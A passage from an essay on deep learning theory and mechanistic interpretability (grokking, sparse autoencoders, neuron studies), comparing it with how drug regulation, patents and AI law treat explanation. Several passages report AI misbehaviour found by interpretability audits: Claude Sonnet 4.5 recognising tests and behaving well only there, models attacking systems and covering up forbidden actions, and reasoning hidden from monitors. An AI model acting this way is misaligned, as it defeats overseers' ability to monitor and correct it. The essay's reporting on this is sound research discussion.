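That author also doubts a popular explanation of why networks do well on new examples. Many researchers believe that flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights make little difference, contain better solutions than sharp ones. If so, the curvature penalty from large steps would explain why those steps sometimes produce better networks as well as faster training. The author suspects that flatness only accompanies some more basic property of good solutions. Researchers could test this by making a solution flatter without changing anything else and checking whether the network does better on new examples.

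Simon and his co-authors set something like a deadline, which most people who expect eventual understanding avoid. They list ten open problems that they expect a theory of training to be able to solve within the next decade. Some, such as what makes a good training method, are worded too loosely for anyone to say when they have been solved. The one about scaling laws is precise. By 2036, somebody should be able to measure a dataset, a network design and a training method, and calculate the exponent before training begins.

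## Interpretability experiments on trained networks

Even a complete theory of training might not show how a particular network adds two numbers. Engineers found the network's design and training method largely by trial and error, and nobody wrote the procedure that the trained network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure by finding the internal features and computations that produce the network's outputs.

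*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a strange science. Nothing in a network is hidden, yet researchers still have to study it by observation. Similarly, a physicist who knew all the fundamental forces and could see and move every atom would still have to discover that hurricanes exist.

### How researchers look inside a network

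Researchers can start with a single neuron, one of the units in a layer, by collecting the texts or pictures that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. This often worked in early image networks, but some neurons responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers came to explain such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across several neurons.

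Suppose a layer has only two neurons and stores three features, A, B and C, as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the neurons read −1 and 1.73, feature B could be present alone with strength 2. But A with strength 1, B with 3 and C with 1 would produce the same readings. Because the readings fit both descriptions, researchers assume that few features are active at once and prefer the description that needs only B.

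A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to thousands or millions of features. It is a second network, which researchers train on recordings of the first network's activity. For each recording *x*, it computes a list of strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative, and rebuilds the recording as *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is the learned pattern for one feature. Training minimises

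(size of the rebuilding error)² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The second term penalises strong or numerous features, and the researcher chooses λ to balance this penalty against accuracy. No one specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find. A person, or now usually another language model, reads the texts that activate each feature and gives it a name.

A feature's name is based only on a correlation, so researchers also change the network's activity to see what happens. They can remove a feature, strengthen it, or replace the activity with activity recorded from a different input. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began bringing up the bridge in almost every conversation.

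Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used this method to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions wrongly when the user seems to intend harm. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The model normally picks out the right option through attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier words. Features for harmful intent combined with a refusal feature to turn attention away from the correct option. When the researchers suppressed that one refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the wrong answers, although they report the recovery only for the questions they were studying.

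To trace a whole chain of causes, researchers train stand-ins called transcoders, each of which imitates what one part of the network does to its input. The stand-ins are made of features, so researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. They discard the weak links and draw the strong ones as a diagram from the prompt to the answer. Because the diagram describes the stand-ins, researchers must then change features in the original network and check that its answer changes as predicted. An ordinary transcoder handles one word at a time, while attention moves information between words. The blog post *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses three kinds of stand-in to cover GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

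In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one, which did not match the mechanism the researchers had found.

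### A network that learned to add

Researchers have given the fullest explanation for a network that only adds numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clocks work the same way with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

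There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers used 30% of them for training. The network soon got every training question right but failed on the others, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The trained network places numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds by turning. It first converts *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k*, the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Its middle layers multiply these values together to find the position of the sum:

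cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

The network computes the sine in a similar way. The last layers then compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every possible answer *c*. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when *c* is the right answer.

A smaller case shows why the network needs several frequencies. The sum of 5 and 4 modulo 7 is 2. The table gives the scores of all seven possible answers.

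| Possible answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 more than its neighbours. Adding other frequencies widens the lead, because every frequency gives the right answer its top score but they give high scores to different wrong answers. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the right answer a lead of less than 0.002. The network mainly used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

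Many networks contain regular patterns that turn out to be irrelevant, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether this one uses the waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything else improved it slightly, presumably because the rest was left over from memorising. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing their activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. The other 79 fitted less well, so even this explanation has some gaps.

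Knowing the mechanism also changed the explanation of grokking. The researchers tested the network at earlier stages of training, with only the five frequencies and then without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the waves, although its accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. That accuracy jumped when weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers that had been masking the waves' effect. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never made the jump.

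Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen. They needed a lot of manual work to explain one tiny network, and their measurements apply only to this task.

### What later work changed

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) extends the account with a proposed reason why the network stops memorising. A circuit that memorises must store each example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the wave circuit needs the same size of weights however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour memorising when there are few examples and waves when there are many. This implies that a network that has learned to add should go back to memorising if researchers continue training it on a much smaller set of examples. When the team tried this, the network did lose its ability to answer new questions. The original grokking curves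 gave no reason to expect that result, so it is strong evidence for the account.

The original description of the addition does not apply to every network. Ziqian Zhong and co-workers reported in 2023 that some networks, depending on how they use attention, skip the multiplication of sines and cosines and instead take the point halfway between the positions of *a* and *b* on the circle. Pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints along the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The signal is weak when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, but the pairs affected differ from one frequency to another. Zhong's team called this method the pizza and the original one the clock. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumes the clock method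 only because its networks use attention.

The clock and pizza algorithms both produce correct answers, so someone who checked only whether an explanation gave the same outputs as the network could easily mistake one for the other.

Explanations of related networks have been less secure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai and co-workers, extended the wave account to other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling five cards. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and co-workers proposed a different mechanism for the same kind of network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that both explanations looked valid but were inconsistent with each other.

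Wilson Wu and co-workers, including Jaburi, found structure that both earlier explanations had missed. They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without running the network on every possible input. The explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles, with about a third of the computation needed to check every input. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. Most interpretability results haven't faced a test this strict.

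Theorists have partly explained why training arrives at waves. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) analyses simplified networks with one hidden layer. Among solutions whose weights have the same overall size, the one that gives the right answer the largest lead over the wrong ones has each neuron tuned to a single frequency. Other mathematical work suggests that gradient descent tends towards such solutions. The 2024 proof doesn't cover how a full transformer learns to add, which the paper says remains hard to understand.

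*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) later found the same waves in a very different network, an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the wave explanation to redesign a network. It removes some of the freedom that networks use to memorise, on the theory that the network will then learn the waves sooner, and tests whether the speed-up on addition also occurs with multiplication. If such designs work reliably, the explanation will have led to a practical improvement, as Carnot's theory did for Diesel.

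### How often explanations of language models succeed

Addition modulo 113 is a single task with 12,769 possible questions, each with one right answer, whereas a language model performs a vast number of tasks. Researchers rarely know in advance what a correct explanation of a language model would look like. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers estimated that their circuit diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even the successful diagrams left out parts of the computation. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying.

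The most optimistic figures are from November 2026 and concern single neurons, which most researchers had given up on. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still a mystery. (Strictly, he counts high and low activity separately for each neuron.)

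Cammarata thinks he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. In the best-known case, an image network seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs so that later neurons could retrieve it, but he says nothing in the network retrieves it. He attributes many other puzzling neurons to gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the end result would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

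These percentages come from different models and different measures, so they don't show that understanding grew fifty-fold in three years. Cammarata says the figure depends on what one counts as a single job and how much weak activity one includes. Counts of unexplained drugs also depended on definitions.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study co-written by Cammarata, tested such descriptions more formally. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random passages are unrelated to what a given neuron responds to. Telling apart two passages about ships when only one activates the neuron would be much harder.

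Tigges and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. They removed a neuron, which harmed the model's predictions, and then put back activity simulated from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Strong activity matters most, since switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. But 73% is an average for single neurons, and errors could add up across neurons when a researcher explains a behaviour that involves hundreds of them.

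In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters praises the Goodfire work but notes that people originally hoped interpretability would let them explain and predict behaviour nobody had seen, including outside the training data. A description that predicts a neuron very well on ordinary text can still fail on the strange prompts that worry people most.

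### When simpler methods do as well

A detailed explanation is more convincing if it lets people do things they couldn't do with a cruder method. Sparse autoencoders have often failed this test. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, the company's researchers expected detectors built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary detectors, but the autoencoder-based detectors mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget selected knowledge.

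The post's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests, misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on a contrasting prompt, and used the difference as a "steering vector". Subtracting this vector from the model's activity made it less aware of being tested, and it then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Changing the model's activity can have side effects, so the model might not have misbehaved at exactly this rate if the tests had fooled it.

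Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that ordinary neurons steer models about as well as directions that researchers have to train. The neurons were also better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually did worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples, which needs no explanation of the network. They were more useful for finding out how a change had affected a model. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested for removing dangerous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the network.

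Autoencoders can still reveal things that nobody was looking for, but they produce too much output. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried averaging the activity over a whole message before looking for features. For one puzzle that a model had got wrong, the ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the averaged ones included a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a message 77% of the time. But the right message could be picked out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, against 95% using the ordinary ones, which often contain the message's exact words.

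*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, which trains one copy of a language model to describe a piece of internal activity in sentences and another to rebuild the activity from those sentences alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions uncovered cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The team checked these cases with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activity, whether or not it is true. In a test of finding out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents that had the descriptions did better than agents without them.

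### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and that people should not deploy such systems without knowing how they work. He argued that people can't stop the technology but can steer it. He wanted interpretability methods to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, much as a brain scan reveals disease.

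Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued the next month that the aim itself was mistaken. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and doubts that anyone could compress it into an explanation people could follow. Meteorologists and psychologists don't explain storms or minds molecule by molecule, and the essay recommends that researchers likewise study networks from the top down, looking for the overall patterns that go with properties such as honesty and learning to control them. It also cites the field's poor record, including months of work at Google DeepMind tracing how a model called Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The resulting account held only partly when the researchers changed the questions slightly.

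The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because much of a language model presumably stores facts, and a person could understand how the model looks up facts without reading them all. Biologists traced chronic myeloid leukaemia to a single abnormal enzyme without describing every molecule in a blood cell. But size is still a reason to doubt that a complete explanation is possible, and nobody can be sure that the important behaviours have causes as simple as that enzyme. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they succeed on new examples. They say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true, and they don't claim to have proved it.

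Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint about the record gained unexpected support from Neel Nanda, who worked out the addition network and went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In the December 2025 post, which he wrote with seven others, he reported that his team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks, a goal that still felt "far out of reach". They had been disappointed by their own progress and other people's. Autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers removed one component, other parts of the network often made up for it, which made the results harder to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use other software, so there was much more to explain.

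The team now starts from a practical problem and tries the simplest method first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. Researchers judge their progress on tasks with a clear result, such as finding a goal secretly trained into a model. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) again used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to show how much a simple method can do. In the post, the team doesn't ask others to stop ambitious work, but wants them to judge it by the same practical results. That standard is harder to accept for anyone who expects benefits only after many years.

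Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He still wants to understand networks fully, because a good explanation can help with failures nobody has thought to test for. His team had trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Their circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. But such models are expensive to train, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that they will become cheap enough to compete with leading ones. Cammarata also disagrees with the pessimists, but because he thinks ordinary networks were never as tangled as they looked. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's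 work during talks with Goodfire.

Anthropic had been the leading advocate of full understanding. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had also "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic science.

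Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with any failure of the old agenda. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. People have so far monitored models partly by reading their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing it down. When a model does that, people have to read its internal activity instead.

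This shift is compatible with Amodei's essay, since a test can detect most problems without explaining the whole network. It bears more directly on the inevitability claim, because the researchers have nearly perfect instruments and an urgent reason to look, yet the urgency is partly what draws them away from complete explanations. They need an answer about this year's model before it goes on sale.

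### What would count as a good explanation

Interpretability researchers still disagree about what they are trying to produce, whereas medicine has had centuries to develop standards of evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could fail. It should also match the network's intermediate steps, not just its outputs. By that test, the clock algorithm is a wrong explanation of a network that uses the pizza algorithm, even though both give the same answer to every sum.

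Several explanations may pass these tests to some degree, so researchers also need a way to choose between them. In their other paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow criteria from the philosophy of science. A good explanation should be simple, connect many observations, succeed on data its inventor hadn't seen, and be hard to adjust whenever it fails. They think current methods especially neglect simplicity and general principles. They favour proofs such as Wu's, because proofs make it possible to see any part of the network the explanation has left out.

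Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues go further and argue that the field needs philosophers as continuing partners. The dispute about neurons gives them some support, because Cammarata's 90% depends on what counts as one job, and more experiments won't settle that by themselves. But philosophers can't settle it alone either. An experiment distinguished the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, and practical tests lowered expectations of sparse autoencoders.

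The four questions about the balloon show how uneven the results are.

| Case | Does it work? | What does it act on? | How do the parts produce the effect? | Does the account predict an untried intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | yes, nearly 100% correct | a few frequencies | known for most neurons | yes, including the return to memorising |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers to users who mean harm | yes, accuracy falls to 48.1% | attention to the correct option | known in outline | yes, for one refusal feature |
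| Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes, it exposes misbehaviour | a direction linked to being tested | unknown | little evidence |

Steering is the most useful of the three in practice and the least understood. Interpretability researchers, like the engineers who built the networks, therefore have methods that work but that they can't fully explain.

Interpretability researchers also improve their tools largely by trial. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool called the J-lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some of these are so noisy that they spoil the result. The improved version sorts the measurements into groups and learns how much weight to give each group. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that work badly. The researchers know that noise was part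 of the problem, but they chose the new version because it scored higher on tests of whether the lens finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Trial and error of this kind works only if the score measures the right thing. Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt a network's activity using few features. The scores went up, but the team later concluded that it had learned little about whether the features were useful. Cardiologists had made a similar mistake when they judged drugs by how well they suppressed premature heartbeats. The DeepMind team now prefers practical tasks, which are closer to what people care about but can also mislead. In the post's example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie would score perfectly on an easy test but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

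## Evidence on who has reason to seek explanations

Google DeepMind's researchers spent 2024 improving an autoencoder score because they had chosen to measure it. Researchers elsewhere also tend to do work that someone will approve, publish or pay for. An explanation takes time and money, so whether a field gets one may depend on who gains from it. Written rules are fairly clear evidence of what regulators and courts demand, but weaker evidence of what researchers then do.

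### What a drug company has to prove

In 1962 the US Congress began requiring companies to show that new drugs are effective as well as safe. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation* (2023), the law calls for "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. The legal definition of that term doesn't mention a drug's mechanism, and Trapotsi and colleagues confirm that a company can win approval without knowing the mechanism.

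Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1997), a company that didn't know its drug's mode of action had to say so on the label. Labels still have a heading for the mechanism of action, according to eCFR, the online edition of the regulations. A company can write something under that heading without knowing how its drug works, as in modafinil's package insert, which states that the mechanism is unknown.

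Knowing how a drug works can still save a company a trial. The FDA has generally wanted two trials, each convincing on its own, but since 1997 the law has explicitly let it accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which may include evidence of the drug's mechanism. Thomas Moore and co-workers estimated that the median cost of the trials behind drugs approved in 2015 and 2016 was $19 million.

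Under the FDA's strict conditions, researchers must understand the disease well and show that the drug acts directly on its main cause. Laronidase, one of the FDA's examples, replaces an enzyme that patients with a rare inherited disease lack. A drug that affects several pathways may not qualify if nobody knows which of them matters, so lithium and metformin would presumably fail.

So the saving mostly goes to companies that start from a well-understood disease and aim a drug at its cause. A company whose drug works for unknown reasons could spend years studying the mechanism and still not meet the conditions, or it could run the second trial. It could also look for one of the six other kinds of confirmatory evidence the FDA lists, which include results in a closely related disease and records of how patients fare without treatment.

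This saving may soon matter to more companies. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft, explains how companies can rely on a single trial with confirmatory evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as a shift away from requiring two trials by default. If one trial becomes the default, more companies will need confirmatory evidence of some kind. But the FDA keeps the same conditions for evidence about mechanisms, so the change does little for a drug whose mechanism nobody understands.

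Knowing a treatment's mechanism helps a company most when it can't find enough patients for a trial. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), also a draft, covers treatments tailored to people with rare genetic conditions of known cause, especially treatments that edit genes or act on RNA. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) points out that the legal standard stays the same. But according to European Pharmaceutical Review, the FDA says a well-supported mechanism may allow a company to add versions of a gene-editing product for mutations its trial didn't include. Howick and his colleagues warned against this kind of extrapolation, though the case for it is about as strong as it can be when two versions of a product differ mainly in which mutation they correct.

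Companies also have a reason to find out how a drug works before they spend money on large trials. Trapotsi and colleagues note that a company may be able to shorten or skip the middle phase of testing if it understands the drug's mechanism well. As a warning, they cite Dimebon, an old allergy drug that went into trials for Alzheimer's disease on the theory that it stabilised mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Smaller trials looked promising, but a large one found no effect on patients' thinking. Researchers later found that the drug mainly acts on a histamine receptor and a serotonin receptor.

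Studying Dimebon's mechanism earlier probably would not have prevented its failure, although Trapotsi and colleagues think it could have. Other companies later aimed drugs on purpose at the serotonin receptor that Dimebon acts on, and two of these drugs, idalopirdine and intepirdine, also failed in large Alzheimer's trials. If Dimebon's developers had known its real target, they might have gone ahead with more confidence.

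The difficulty of explaining how drugs work can also lead a company to avoid unexplained drugs instead of trying to explain them. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* (Andrade, Bento and colleagues, 2016) states that developers don't strictly need to know a drug's target in the early stages, though knowing it helps them improve the compound. But finding the target of a drug discovered by its effects has been slow and sometimes fruitless, which has discouraged some companies from looking for drugs that way.

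### What a patent rewards

To get a US patent, inventors must describe their invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, but they don't have to know how it works. In 1911 the Supreme Court, ruling on a patent for a rubber tyre, said that an inventor may be "baldly empirical" and need not understand the scientific principles. An appeals court repeated the point in 1989 in the case of Joseph Newman, who claimed that his machine put out more energy than it took in. Newman lost because government tests found that it put out less.

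Researchers who explain how a treatment could work may earn nothing from it if they haven't found a product. Scientists at the University of Rochester had worked out that a drug that blocked COX-2 but not COX-1 should relieve pain with less harm to the stomach, and the university patented treatment with such drugs. In 2004 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the patent was invalid because it didn't describe any compound that would do this. Companies that had found such compounds could sell them without paying the university.

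Patents help people who later want to explain how an invention works, because the inventor has to publish how to make it. A company that relies on secrecy gives outsiders much less to study, and many AI companies keep the details of their best models secret.

### One number per paper

Machine learning researchers don't need a regulator's approval for a new training method. They mostly have to persuade one another, and the quickest way is a good score on a shared test. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) attributes the field's speed to researchers sharing data, sharing code that others can run immediately, and competing on public tasks with a fixed measure of success. He calls this combination frictionless reproducibility.

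A researcher can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. The score summarizes a whole contribution in one number, so everyone can see what is worth copying. Reproducing earlier work is much harder for psychologists. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large check of earlier work in which researchers could reproduce only 31% of the analyses and found 38% of the code unusable.

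Donoho notes that a typical machine learning paper reports how a particular program performs on a particular dataset by a particular measure, so its claims are modest and easy to check. Older scientific papers relied heavily on reasoning about hypothetical interventions, but Donoho finds that younger data scientists have little patience for thought experiments and would rather run an actual experiment. Mechanistic understanding requires predicting the results of untried interventions, but a researcher can top a leaderboard without doing so.

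Winning a contest also draws later research toward the winning method. After a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, deep learning attracted a great deal of money and many researchers. Donoho argues that other designs, easier to explain and needing less computation, could have done equally well and might have attracted the investment instead. Nobody can test this, but the worry is reasonable, because entries in a contest judged only on accuracy get no credit for being easy to explain.

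The same habits make explanations easier to find. Santurkar and colleagues could test the usual account of batch normalization so thoroughly partly because the method and the photographs were public. Contests can also reward people for finding hidden structure, provided the organisers know the right answer. Donoho describes one, supported by the drug company Eli Lilly, for methods of identifying subgroups of patients in clinical trials. The organisers generated artificial data, so they knew the true subgroups and could score how well entrants found them. More than 100 competitors took part, for a first prize of $30,000 and a second of $15,000. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they train a secret goal into a model and ask others to find it, but explanations of an ordinary language model can't be scored this way because nobody knows the right answers.

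Published papers suggest that machine learning researchers value performance most. Abeba Birhane and colleagues reported in 2022 that nearly all of 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences presented performance as a merit. This shows what influential papers emphasise, but not whether reviewers rejected good explanatory ones. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon and co-authors, conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity over simple insights, and scientists feel pressure to add an engineering benefit to work about understanding. These claims are testimony from theorists about their own field, not measurements.

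There is less evidence on hiring. Donoho mentions thousands of highly paid hires in deep learning, but does not say how many were hired to explain the methods and how many to improve them.

He complains that large companies other than Meta often withhold their data and models, so outsiders can't reproduce the work. In 2023 he expected open researchers to catch up, but the strongest models are still closed. Outsiders can examine the neurons of an open model such as Qwen, but the detailed circuit diagrams of Claude came from Anthropic's own researchers. Zittrain's fear that academics would lose access to the methods they want to explain has partly come true.

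### What AI law requires

AI law, like drug law, relies mainly on testing and documentation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest towards requiring explanations. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used to judge job applicants, must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. People significantly affected by certain decisions can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An employer could answer both questions without knowing which of the system's computations produced the result.

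The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, document the results and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Neither law requires a developer to explain how its model works inside, and neither has anything like the FDA's arrangement, in which a company that understands its drug well enough may be able to run one fewer trial.

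Simon and his co-authors argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the quantities that matter. That would help, but regulators have for decades controlled drugs whose mechanisms are unexplained by testing their effects. The harder problem is that a model, unlike a drug, can recognise a test and behave well in it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If that becomes common, regulators may have a stronger reason to ask how models work internally.

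### When an explanation is worth its cost

Suppose engineers need 50 training runs to find good settings for a network, and an explanation costing $200,000 would let them manage with five. If each run costs $100, the explanation saves only $4,500 and isn't worth buying. At $1 million per run, it saves $45 million. It breaks even when a run costs about $4,400.

Expensive experiments can give researchers a reason to seek explanations, and the rules for carrying settings over from small networks to large ones are an example. Greg Yang and co-workers tuned a network of 40 million weights and used the settings on one with 6.7 billion. The tuning cost only 7% as much as training the large network once, and the result beat the published scores of a similar model. But when experiments are expensive, any reliable rule is useful, even if nobody knows why it works. Companies planned expensive training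 runs with scaling laws that nobody could explain.

Knowing how a method works is more useful when the method fails and further trials of the same kind won't help. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab works by binding to a protein called HER2. Trapotsi and colleagues explain that a mutation at the binding site can make a cancer resistant. Changing the dose would not solve that problem, but because biologists know which signalling pathway HER2 controls, they can look for another protein to target that also affects the pathway.

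Failure doesn't guarantee an explanation, though. The diabetes drug troglitazone left the market because it damaged the liver, and its close relative rosiglitazone was later linked with heart disease. Researchers have since used computers to fit both drugs into more than 67,000 protein structures and found some proteins that might be responsible. Pharmacologists still don't fully understand either side effect.

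Safety gives people a different reason to seek explanations, because some experiments are too dangerous to run. Engineers can use people's complaints about a chatbot's mistakes to improve it. But they can't use trial and error to find out whether a powerful AI system would do serious damage if it had the chance, because a single failure might be the disaster they were trying to prevent.

Industrial managers seem to value science that stays close to such practical problems. Nelson cites a survey by Klevorick and colleagues (1995), including himself, in which research executives named the academic sciences that had contributed most to their successes. They tended to choose applied fields, such as materials science and computer science, over physics or mathematics. The survey dates from the early 1980s and records opinions, and executives may overlook physics that reached them through engineering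 textbooks. It also didn't distinguish between useful findings that were mechanisms and those that were only dependable rules. It still suggests that companies benefit from research into why their methods work, although Nelson says that universities and public laboratories do much of it.

### Why AI companies fund interpretability

AI companies mostly give safety as their reason for seeking explanations. Dario Amodei did so in his essay, and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind do so now.

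Amodei's essay also gives a commercial reason. Some customers can't use a model whose decisions they can't explain. For example, the law may require mortgage lenders to give reasons for their decisions. He said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into an advantage in such markets.

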